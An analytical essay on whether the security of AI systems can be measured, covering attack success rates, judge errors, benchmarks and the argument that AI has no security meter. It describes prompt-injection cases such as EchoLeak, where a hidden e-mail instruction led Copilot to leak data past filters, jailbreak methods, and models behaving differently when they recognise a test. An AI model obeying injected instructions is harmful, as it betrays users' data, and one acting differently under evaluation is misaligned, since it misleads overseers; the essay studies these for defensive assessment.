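# Whether the security of AI systems can be measured, and the case for relying on organisational processes

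## What measuring the security of an AI system would require

AI security is the work of stopping people from turning AI systems against those who use or own them. It draws on computer security and on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical way trained models work. People who buy, build or regulate AI systems often want a security meter, a single numerical rating of how secure a system is that lets them rank it against others. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning argued in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) that no such meter exists for AI. To judge that claim, readers need some idea of what a meter would have to do.

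Suppose a firm has to choose between two AI assistants that read and summarise employees' e-mail, search the company's files and draft replies. The first supplier advertises that its assistant blocked 99% of attacks in testing, and the second that its model achieved a record score at finding software flaws. The firm cannot tell from these claims which assistant is more secure.

### Failures that somebody chooses

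Security usually means maintaining a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against an opponent who chooses the attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define these properties for AI in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality means protecting sensitive information from unauthorised access and disclosure, and it is breached if an outsider obtains a draft contract from the e-mail assistant. Integrity is violated when an attacker makes the system serve the attacker's ends instead of its intended ones. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a case where an instruction in a fake marketing e-mail makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Availability is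 lost when an attacker prevents other people from getting timely answers from the system.

Reliability is a different property from security. A reliable system seldom fails in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make it fail. In January 2026, customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant much like the two in the example, reported that its chat function was drawing on e-mails labelled confidential, despite a rule meant to exclude them. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed this to a code issue that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. No attacker was involved, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures from their taxonomy.

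Eleven months later, the same product had flaws that an attacker could exploit. Faisal (2026) reported in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the research group Cato AI Labs disclosed three of them on 3 December 2026, under the name ReLeak. With any of the three, a single e-mail could have made Copilot send confidential data to the attacker, even if the recipient never read it. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

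A code error and an attack might cause the firm similar losses, but the risk of each has to be calculated differently. A code error affects whichever messages happen to trigger it, so its past frequency is a fair guide to its future frequency. An attacker who finds the one wording in a million that works will use it every time, and will send it to the people with the most to lose.

Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these attacks closely, described a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to e-mail his AI assistant and get it to leak a secret. Some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. If those attempts had been a random sample of the mail the assistant would receive in future, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one message in 2,000 would get through. (With no successes in *n* independent trials, the upper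 limit is roughly 3/*n*.) But the attempts were whatever the volunteers happened to think of, so that limit doesn't apply. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' efforts to train models against such attacks are working, but still advised against any deployment where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get in.

### Who attacks what

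The firm is buying a system, which consists of a model and its prompts, tools, data, permissions and surrounding software. The model is the trained network, in this case a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of systems in which a language model acts through tools, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) complain that most security research still covers only the model.

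No system is secure against everybody, so a claim of security needs a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives one for an earlier Copilot flaw, which researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft in early 2025. In this model, the attacker wants sensitive information from the organisation's files or messages. They have no inside access and cannot query Copilot, so they can only send an employee an e-mail or a document. The employee uses Copilot in the normal way, and Copilot can read whatever the employee can read. The firm in the example could adopt this threat model almost word for word. It would need a second one for a dishonest employee, which might well rank its two candidates differently.

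Two very common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do what its developer forbids. In prompt injection, somebody attacks the user by hiding instructions in content that the system reads, which make the system act against the user. (The NIST glossary calls this *indirect* prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" for a wider class.) Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably separates them. Xu and colleagues call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". The firm would learn rather little about the security of an e-mail assistant from a supplier's jailbreak figures, because it mostly trusts its staff but has no reason to trust its incoming mail.

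People mix up the names of the methods testers use to look for such weaknesses. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system and report the weaknesses found. A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system on its owner's behalf. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a 2025 article that cybersecurity red teams imitate a real attacker and try to gain unauthorised access to a specific target. In AI, it said, the term is fuzzier, and to many people it means trying to make a model produce unwanted outputs. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that a red team spent a month testing its assistant even if nobody tried to get a file out by e-mail.

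Assurance, the broader notion, means having grounds for justified confidence that a system has a property, whether or not anyone can measure that property. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough to assure computer systems that pose significant risks. Assurance does not always require a score, either. For example, if an engineer can show that an assistant has no channel for sending data outside the company, the company has good grounds for confidence on that point.

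### Secure models in insecure products

EchoLeak depended on several separate failures. In Reddy and Gujral's account, a filter meant to catch injected instructions missed the attacker's e-mail. Copilot then placed the outsider's text alongside internal documents, and the model followed the instructions in it. A second filter failed to remove an outbound link from the answer. The program that displayed the answer opened the link automatically, and a rule against contacting unknown sites did not stop it because the request went through a Microsoft service that the rule allowed. Only one of these failures, following the injected instructions, was in the model itself. A more resistant model would have made a leak less likely, but properly blocking outbound requests would have prevented this one even if the model followed every instruction it was given.

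A firm could also build an insecure product around the most resistant model on the market, if the product's document search returns files that the user has no right to see. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software-security community, has testers query the search directly, bypassing the model. If the search returns such files, it fails the test even if the model later withholds them, because the data has already crossed the access boundary.

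AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay mainly about misuse, goes further and argues that most safety questions about a model cannot be answered until someone specifies the context in which it works. Its example is phishing, where the e-mail itself is ordinary and the malicious content is on a linked page that the model never sees. The essay adds that the argument applies less strongly to problems such as prompt injection. This caveat seems right, because the choice of model matters a good deal there. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, posted results from one benchmark on which attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 43.9%. A buyer should care about a gap that wide, but it is a gap between models, and the firm is choosing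 between products, which may even run on the same model.

### Being good at security work

The second brochure's record score at finding software flaws measures how well the assistant does security work, but the firm asked how well it withstands attack. Xu and colleagues divide their whole survey by this distinction, separating threats to AI agents and the defences against them from the use of agents for attack and defence in cybersecurity. People easily confuse the two, perhaps because both are called "AI security", and the Berryville Institute warns that a model which performs well on security tasks "is not necessarily a secure model."

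Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models with hidden instructions, and found that a model's general capability was only weakly correlated with its resistance to the attacks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but also the most vulnerable, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The finding bears on the brochure only indirectly, because it concerns general capability rather than skill at security work. According to Xu and colleagues, developers can use an agent's security skills to find and repair the agent's own weaknesses, but the score is no evidence that they have done so.

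### Five requirements for a security meter

A number that answered the firm's question would have to meet five requirements.

1. Validity: it measures resistance to attack, and not a stand-in for it.
2. Comparability: its values mean the same thing for different systems.
3. Adaptation: it holds against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change the attack to fit it.
4. Durability: it stays true when the model, the tools or the setting change.
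5. Resistance to gaming: nobody can raise it without raising security.

Two familiar instruments, a thermometer and the crash-test rating of a new car, help to show what each of these excludes.

A thermometer also shows a stand-in, the length of a column of liquid, but this works because the liquid expands with heat and very little else. No similar law links the stand-ins for security to security itself. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, in which a tester defines bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and then measures it with great precision. That measure would not be valid, and neither are more respectable ones, such as the flaw-finding score or the number of hours a red team worked.

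Measuring the security of AI systems would require scores that can be compared from one system to another. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test, as with crash ratings for cars. Chouldechova and colleagues find that comparisons of attack success rates (the share of attack goals that testers judge achieved) often fail this condition. They liken such comparisons to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. In results that Schneier posted, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with fifteen, and a supplier could publish either figure. When VentureBeat set out what four large developers had published about prompt injection in 2026, the documents and the tests behind them differed from one company to the next. Even a single flaw can get two scores. The Hacker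 News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity of one Copilot flaw at 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

A measure of an AI system's security would have to account for the best an attacker can do after seeing the defence. The analogies with thermometers and car safety don't cover this, because the weather does not adapt to the thermometer, nor a lamp post to the car that hits it. Attackers do adapt, and Dziemian and colleagues point to defences that had reported no successful attacks until somebody designed attacks to fit them. Measuring security this way does not require any system to be perfectly secure. Schneier thinks it impossible to prevent prompt injection in the general case, but a sound measure could still give every assistant on the market a poor score.

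A crash rating lasts for years because the factory keeps building the same car, whereas AI products change while people are using them. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025 on its own servers, without customers having to do anything, and a supplier can swap the model or add a tool just as quietly. The firm using the product also changes it each time it connects another folder. CSET calls a red-team result a snapshot under specific conditions, and OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system and to repeat the test regularly. A meter could satisfy durability by giving readings that remain valid after such changes, or by taking so little effort to read, like a thermometer, that people can check it again whenever the system changes.

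A measure of security must also be hard to game. A thermometer fails this requirement, because a child who wants to stay home from school can hold it against a lamp. A carmaker could likewise game a crash test by strengthening only the part of the body that the test barrier strikes. The Berryville Institute cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents gave near-perfect scores to programs that had not completed a single task. Those benchmarks covered agents' abilities in general, but a supplier could exploit the same kind of weakness in a security test by training a model to recognise the test's stock phrases. Removing functions can also raise a score, but it isn't gaming, because it makes the system more secure. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches after EchoLeak reportedly included options to keep Copilot from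 using outside communications in some settings. An assistant restricted in that way would deserve its better score, but it would ignore some of the mail that the firm bought it to read.

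## The argument that AI has no security meter

Gary McGraw and three colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small nonprofit in Virginia, released *No Security Meter for AI* on 13 May 2026. They argue that AI has no security meter and never will, and they recommend good assurance processes as a way to make progress without one.

McGraw runs the institute and has worked on software security for about thirty years. In McGraw and Farrow's *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024), he recalls that when he joined Cigital, a Virginia software firm, in 1995, he had a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science but knew nothing about security. He started on a project to automatically find buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program write more data into a stretch of memory than it holds, so that an attacker can overwrite adjacent memory. In 2009 he helped to create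 the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, a survey-based record of firms' software security activities.

McGraw has also tried to build something like a meter. His curriculum vitae (McGraw, 2026) lists a 1996 conference paper, written with four colleagues, on defining "an adaptive software security metric". A year later he published another on why developers should scrap penetrate-and-patch, the practice of breaking into finished software and fixing the flaws found. His current recommendation for AI looks a lot like the instrument he helped to build for software. The resemblance is a reason to examine closely the step in his argument that leads to this recommendation, though not to dismiss the recommendation itself.

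A week after the paper was published, Schneier (2026) reposted its executive summary in *On AI Security*, adding only "Good report". His endorsement carries some weight because he is one of the most widely read writers on computer security, but he gave no argument for it. He has also known McGraw for many years. McGraw served from 2000 to 2006 on the advisory board of Counterpane, the company Schneier founded.

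The executive summary is a string of questions and answers. Rearranged as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. Benchmarks do not work even for measuring what an AI system can do.
2. Security is an emergent property of a whole system, which makes it harder to score than a capability.
3. Software security never got a meter. Over thirty years its practitioners moved from penetration tests to code analysis, then to architectural risk analysis, and finally to process models such as BSIMM.
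4. AI security in 2026 stands about where software security stood in 1998.
5. So people who want secure AI should manage risk through good assurance processes and clean up their "WHAT piles", which means roughly their training data.

### Benchmarks and emergence

McGraw and his colleagues distrust benchmarks for two main reasons. Publishing a benchmark contaminates it, because the questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, and most benchmarks test narrow performance instead of real capability. Other researchers share the worry. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 110 studies of the shortcomings of AI benchmarks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) finds that benchmarks for AI agents in security-critical roles have exploitable weaknesses, go out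 of date, and leave it uncertain how an agent will behave when it runs.

The premise still claims more than this evidence supports. A review that collects studies of shortcomings cannot show how many benchmarks are sound. Abdelnabi and colleagues also propose ways of building better ones, which would be pointless if benchmarks could not work at all. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that nobody should trust a benchmark score without checking how the test works, and this is enough for the rest of the argument.

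Security is well described as an emergent property, one that belongs to the arrangement of the parts and not to any one of them. To exploit EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw described above, an attacker needed several components to fail together. Phil Venables, formerly head of information security at Goldman Sachs and then at Google Cloud, made a similar point on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, which McGraw hosts. He compared AI agents to the early internet, when companies had web servers, browsers, firewalls and databases, and the main problems came from how people put them together.

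But a property can be emergent and still be measurable. Temperature is emergent, since no single molecule has one, yet a thermometer measures it. McGraw himself told Venables that one can ask what an ant colony is doing without painting a number on each ant. The better reason to think security is hard to score is that an attacker chooses where to attack. A thermometer works because the motions of countless molecules average out, whereas an attacker looks for the exception. An attacker would be just as much of a problem in a system with only one part.

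### Software's thirty years without a meter

In a black-box penetration test, testers attack a program from outside without seeing its code. Code analysis searches the source for known kinds of mistake. Architectural risk analysis looks for flaws in the design, which can exist even if every line of code is correct. BSIMM looks at the organisation that writes the software. Each method can reveal something useful about a program's security, but none measures how secure the finished program is.

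The Berryville Institute says in its newsletter that security has always been hard to measure, even in traditional software. The argument depends on a stronger claim, that people have seriously tried to measure it and failed. The best evidence comes from Vilhelm Verendel's 2009 review, *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*. He surveyed work published between 1981 and 2008 and classified it by its view of security, what it tried to quantify, what it assumed and how researchers had validated it. He concluded that the validity of most methods was "still strikingly unclear". Researchers had too rarely validated their methods or compared them against empirical data. They had also borrowed many assumptions from other fields without good evidence that these hold for systems in operation. Reliability theory, one of the fields he names, developed around components that wear out or fail by chance,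 not around deliberate attacks.

The review supports the premise about software, within limits. Verendel calls a hypothesis "weak" when nobody has properly tested it, which doesn't make it false. When the security engineer Adam Shostack discussed the paper on his blog, in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a reader named Russell pointed out that Verendel explicitly declines to reject the idea of quantification. Shostack himself objected that it is too broad to ask whether numbers can correctly represent "security", as it would be for "health", many aspects of which can be usefully measured. A doctor can learn a good deal from a patient's blood pressure without having a meter for health as a whole. Similarly, a firm might have several sound measures of parts of its security but no single number for all of it.

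Verendel's review ends in 2008, so it also can't settle how things stand now. Another of Shostack's readers, Cormac, predicted that anyone who repeated the review in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion. He seems to have been right about the papers. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) cites a later survey that found 346 software security metrics in 63 papers, compared with the 90 models and metrics in Verendel's review. It also cites Verendel for the view that the validity of quantitative approaches is largely unclear. Citing Verendel doesn't test the newer metrics, so the case for the years since 2008 is weaker, but a paper on security metrics would probably have mentioned it if one of the 346 had turned out to be a security meter.

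### The comparison with 1998

According to the newsletter, the software industry of 1998 cared mostly about buffer overflows and penetration tests, and most people in security in 2026 have not moved beyond prompt injection and red teams when they discuss AI. In both periods, people focused on one famous kind of attack and on trying it against finished products. McGraw had already objected, in the interview with Farrow, to the idea that anyone could try known attacks on a new system, find nothing and declare it secure.

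The comparison is less helpful as a guide to what comes next, because software security's next step was to read the code, and reading a language model's code reveals very little about what the model will do. McGraw (2023) explains the difference with triangles in the slides *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*. A conventional programmer specifies *how* to find a triangle, by looking for three intersecting line segments. The builder of a machine-learning system specifies *what* to find, by supplying several pictures of triangles and hoping that the model solves the problem in a reasonable way. The model's behaviour then depends on the pile of examples, which is where the phrase "WHAT piles" comes from, and McGraw calls data the most important aspect of machine-learning security.

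Cleaning the piles of training data would help against some attacks. An attacker can poison a training set by planting examples in it, and a model trained on confidential records may later reveal them. But McGraw himself said in 2024 that the data sets are too big to check, and that nobody knows what "clean" would mean for a large part of the internet. He also remarked that only very rich companies can build the largest models. The firm choosing an e-mail assistant, for instance, never sees the training data, so it cannot clean it. McGraw proposed that regulators make the builders disclose what went into a model, much as food companies list what is in a can. Disclosure would give the buyer some information, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, where the missing safeguard was a block on outgoing requests.

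### Three claims that need different support

People may draw three conclusions from the argument: that AI has no security meter now, that it can never have one, and that processes are the only reliable assurance. Someone who agrees with one can easily end up defending another.

Showing that no security meter exists today means checking each candidate and finding that it fails at least one requirement, such as validity or resistance to gaming. A single working meter would refute the claim, so it has to be rechecked as new instruments appear. One of the newest is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which came out five months after the Berryville paper. Its developers use explicit scoring criteria, check their automated evaluator against human judgements, and keep records so that others can reproduce the results. This answers several common complaints about benchmarks. But the developers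 say that its results should be read together with the model's baseline rate of unsafe responses, presumably because a jailbreak can add little if a model already gives dangerous answers to plain questions. The benchmark therefore does not refute the claim, since one figure is not enough even for jailbreaks, and the buyer of an e-mail assistant has more to fear from prompt injection.

McGraw and his colleagues go further, writing that "no matter what we do" there will be no security meter for AI. The Berryville Institute repeated the line unchanged in the abstract for a seminar by McGraw at Purdue University on 11 November 2026. To support this claim, they would need an argument that covers methods nobody has invented yet. Thirty years of failure in software is a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't rule out such methods, and Verendel did not claim that his review did.

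A better candidate is the argument that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because the next attack might always succeed. This rules out a test that certifies perfect security, but a meter only has to rank systems correctly. Ruling out a meter would require showing that no ranking can last, perhaps because a new attack technique can always reverse it. The executive summary contains no such argument, so its "never" is best read as a forecast by people with long experience.

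The forecast also seems to conflict with another line in the same summary, where McGraw and his colleagues ask whether a measurement effort like the one in software security will work for AI and answer "Probably." The two statements are compatible if they have in mind measurement of the BSIMM kind, which counts what an organisation does about security without establishing how secure its products are. On that reading, there will probably be a way to measure organisations' work on AI security, but never a way to measure how secure the resulting systems are.

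McGraw and his colleagues write in the summary that good assurance processes allow "real progress". This is a much weaker claim than that processes are the *only* reliable assurance, which the summary does not say. A reader can confuse the two because the summary recommends so little else. Someone defending the stronger claim would have to show both that processes reliably lead to secure systems and that no other evidence, including tests and proofs, can give justified confidence. The second part already looks doubtful, because a firm can be confident that an assistant with no outbound channel will not send its data out, whatever processes the maker followed.

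Venables offers perhaps the best argument for the smaller claim. He expects thousands of attack techniques over the coming years, too many to handle one by one, so he wants organisations to manage whole classes of control: the software lifecycle, data governance, operational risk, identity and access, and continuous testing. A rule that limits what an agent may do, for example, can work against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But the advice to apply *good* processes assumes that somebody can tell which processes are good, and this takes some evidence about results, such as whether organisations that use a process suffer fewer breaches. Such evidence could be much cruder than a meter, but people who think that security cannot be measured at all would have trouble accepting it.

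### Whether there is enough practice to survey

An AI version of BSIMM would need organisations that already secure their AI systems, because BSIMM describes what software security programmes do rather than prescribing practices. McGraw asked Venables on the podcast whether enough people are securing machine learning effectively to supply stable data, or whether it is too early. Venables thought the field was "on the cusp" of being able to do it, and suggested the Berryville Institute as a home for the project. He pointed to Google's Secure AI Framework; the Frontier Model Forum, where the leading developers work together to protect their models; and AIUC-1, a list of controls that audit firms can check.

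McGraw replied "Maybe", and said he had been asking more about groups inside companies than about umbrella organisations. His hesitation seems right, because a framework lists what its writers think companies should do, and BSIMM requires evidence of what they actually do. Venables then gave one example of real practice, the banks. They have used algorithms and machine learning for years, and they have security staff, compliance staff and lawyers who understand the subject, as well as teams that validate models. Even there, several teams share the work, and Venables said this much structure is rare outside banking.

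A first survey would not need many participants. According to Synopsys' *What is BSIMM*, the initial study covered nine firms, whereas Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* draws on 111 organisations. Nine banks could probably supply enough material for a first AI edition, and it could appear much sooner than BSIMM did for the software industry of 1998, which waited eleven years. That edition would show how banks look after their models. It would give customers of a start-up selling an e-mail assistant little idea of what to expect, because the start-up might have none of the teams that do this work in a bank.

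## Attack success rates, benchmarks and composite scores

The first supplier in the example says that its e-mail assistant blocked 99% of attacks in testing, which is an attack success rate of 1%. Developers and researchers routinely use such rates to argue that one model is safer than another, so these rates are the obvious candidates for a measure of security. Whether 1% is a good result depends on which attacks the testers tried, how often they tried them, and who decided what counted as a success.

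### How testers make a rate

Testers begin with a list of attack goals. For the e-mail assistant, one goal might be to make it send a contract to an outside address, and another to make it delete a meeting. The testers attempt each goal one or more times, and a judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, another language model, or a program that checks a fact, such as whether the contract arrived. The testers then combine the verdicts on each goal and average over all the goals.

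Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate, much like an opinion poll result, as an estimate. It estimates the probability that an attacker with stated resources achieves a goal drawn from a stated population of goals, judged by the true criterion of success. A comparison of two rates is sound if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its own probability accurately. The paper gives examples of well-known jailbreak studies that fail one condition or the other.

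The denominator of an attack success rate also varies. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the rate as the share of goals achieved, but some developers also publish the share of individual attempts that worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model, gives both for a test of prompt injection in coding tasks. Across 8,000 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, or 32.5%.

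### Trying again

If each try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.01 and 392 tries, this comes to 98%. On those assumptions, an assistant that blocks 99% of attacks would eventually fail on nearly every goal if the attacker could keep trying.

Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 attempts from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89% for that method, against 31% for GCG, which adds a string of computer-optimised characters to the request. Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers under each of 49 model settings, or 392 per request. A scoring program picked the most promising answer, and the request counted as a success if that answer complied. GCG got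 only one answer per request, so the comparison can't show which method is more effective.

The same paper reports an experiment without a jailbreak. The researchers took 160 requests from a large study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and repetition may work less well on newer models. Still, anyone who advertises a clever attack, or a defence against one, ought to show first how often simply repeating the request succeeds.

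The formula is only a rough guide to real tests, because some goals are harder than others. For example, the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). Anthropic says the attacks came from a contest in which thousands of people refined their methods against leading models, and that Gray Swan kept the attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rate as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

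If every target had given way with a probability of 4.7% on each attempt, the formula would predict about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The first prediction is close and the second is far too high. Targets of unequal difficulty would explain this. The easy ones fall early, and further attempts go into the hard ones, where they achieve little. Suppose that 63% of the targets each gave way on 7.5% of attempts and the other 37% never did. The rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. (Attempts that resemble one another would also flatten the curve, since a target that resists one will probably resist its near-copies.)

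The 37% of targets that withstood the test may still be unsafe. Suppose each of them gave way once in 10,000 attempts on average, instead of never. The attacker's success rate after a hundred attempts would rise by less than half a percentage point, too little to notice, but after 10,000 attempts the attacker would have achieved about 86% of the goals. A test with a hundred attempts therefore can't distinguish targets that never give way from targets that rarely do, and the difference is large for an attacker who can send thousands of e-mails. A firm needs to know roughly how many attempts an attacker could make against it before somebody noticed, and a supplier can't provide that number in its sales material.

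### When the judge is wrong

The judge makes two kinds of error. It can miss real successes, and it can count harmless responses as successes. Call the true attack success probability α, the share of real successes that the judge recognises TPR (the true positive rate), and the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes FPR (the false positive rate). For one attempt per goal, the rate that testers should expect to measure is

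E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate, 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The first system scores 0.46 and the second 0.60. These scores would result if the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, while on the second it recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30%. A buyer would see a 14-point difference in security that comes entirely from the judge's errors. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both systems.

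Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which this happened. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Testers can correct for such errors if they measure them, which requires people to check a sample of verdicts separately for each system. Solving the formula for α then gives (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which recovers 0.5 for both systems in the example. However, Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies seldom report the judge's performance for each system.

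False positives matter most for the systems that resist attack best. If the true attack success rate is 0.2% and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.2%, roughly six times too high. The error grows with repeated attempts. With 50 attempts per goal and independent errors, the same judge would count about 40% of the goals as achieved even if every attack failed. It is therefore encouraging that Anthropic's recent browser tests use a program to check whether the injection had its intended effect. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had used a smaller language model as the judge and warned that it might produce false positives.

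An attack success rate can also mislead when the judge is accurate, if the test counts acceptable answers as violations. The study of 17 jailbreak methods counted it as a violation when a model gave tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the study's ten requests about political activities and thought that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but a buyer can learn almost nothing about security from a high rate on requests like these.

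### One model, many rates

Even if a tester gets the goals, the attempts and the judge right, the attack success rate applies only to the setting tested. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that searches for injections and learns from what works. In coding tasks, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking (a mode in which it reasons at length before acting), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and Shade achieved 78.6% of the goals within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

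The percentages are less precise than they look. Anthropic ran its later computer-use test on 14 scenarios, and 78.6% equals 11 out of 14, so one scenario more or less would probably have changed the result by about seven points.

The rate also depends on the strength of the attacker, as the computer-use test shows. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Shade failed to beat it in this setting with extended thinking on, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. A score of zero left no room to measure improvement, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. The new attacker succeeded against the same model in the same mode on 28.0% of first attempts and on 78.6% of goals within 200 attempts. A buyer who had read the earlier zero as a measure of security would have been badly wrong. Anthropic had warned in the report containing that result that the model was not immune to prompt injection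 and that determined attackers with enough time would probably succeed more often.

By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting results for Opus 5 on several tests. The first column below comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with developers and with the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and tool use. The other columns give the share of individual attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's tests of particular settings. All figures are for models with extended thinking and without extra safeguards. Lower figures are better.

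| Model | IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding | Graphical computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Opus 5 ranks first on the IPI benchmark and in computer use, while Sonnet 5 ranks first in coding and browsing. Mythos 5 is nearly as good as the best model in three columns, but in the fourth, almost a third of attack attempts against it succeed. Its coding result alone would have given no reason to expect that.

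Safeguards around the model can eliminate such differences. In what Anthropic calls auto mode, one program inspects incoming content for injections and another blocks dangerous actions. In the browser test with auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. A firm that buys a browser assistant with these safeguards would have little reason to care that, without them, one of the underlying models does thirty times worse than another.

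The tests also change between reports. In February, attackers succeeded in 0.29% of browser attempts against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and no safeguards. In July, the figure for Opus 5 was 3.70%, about thirteen times as high. But Anthropic had replaced the 389 scenarios of the first test with 129 others, which it chose so that the model would always see the attack. The two figures therefore can't be compared, even though they have nearly the same label.

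Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report gives Opus 4.5 an attack success rate of 16.5% after a hundred attempts on the ART benchmark, compared with the 63% reported elsewhere. The lower figure covers only instructions hidden in outside data and reflects corrections to the grading. The 63% figure probably also includes jailbreaks and attacks by the user, because Anthropic included a combined chart in its original report and noted there that rates rose across the board when those attacks were added. The lower figure is more relevant to the e-mail assistant, although news coverage used the higher one.

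Another problem is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 drew attention to in late 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of the model's general behaviour in which reviewers used tools that read its internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the report hardly estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

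The audit did not measure prompt injection, so it does not show that the injection figures are wrong. But if a model behaves more cautiously when its input looks like a test, its measured attack success rate will be lower than its rate in deployment, and neither a better judge nor more attempts would correct that.

### Benchmarks as targets

A benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring so that different people can run the same test. This removes some of the problems with comparing results, but the fixed tasks create others. Abdelnabi and colleagues examine these problems in benchmarks for AI agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software. The second supplier's brochure is based on tests of this kind.

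The first difficulty is that benchmarks go out of date. Researchers in intrusion detection, the automatic spotting of break-ins, kept using data sets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although these were obsolete within two years. In CyberGym, a current benchmark, agents try to reproduce 1,507 known software vulnerabilities. As fixes and descriptions of such flaws are published, later models can score higher by remembering them, while the newest kinds of flaw are missing from the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that a model may even benefit from having learned the usual format of such tests, without having seen any of the questions. If so, keeping the questions secret would not fully solve the problem.

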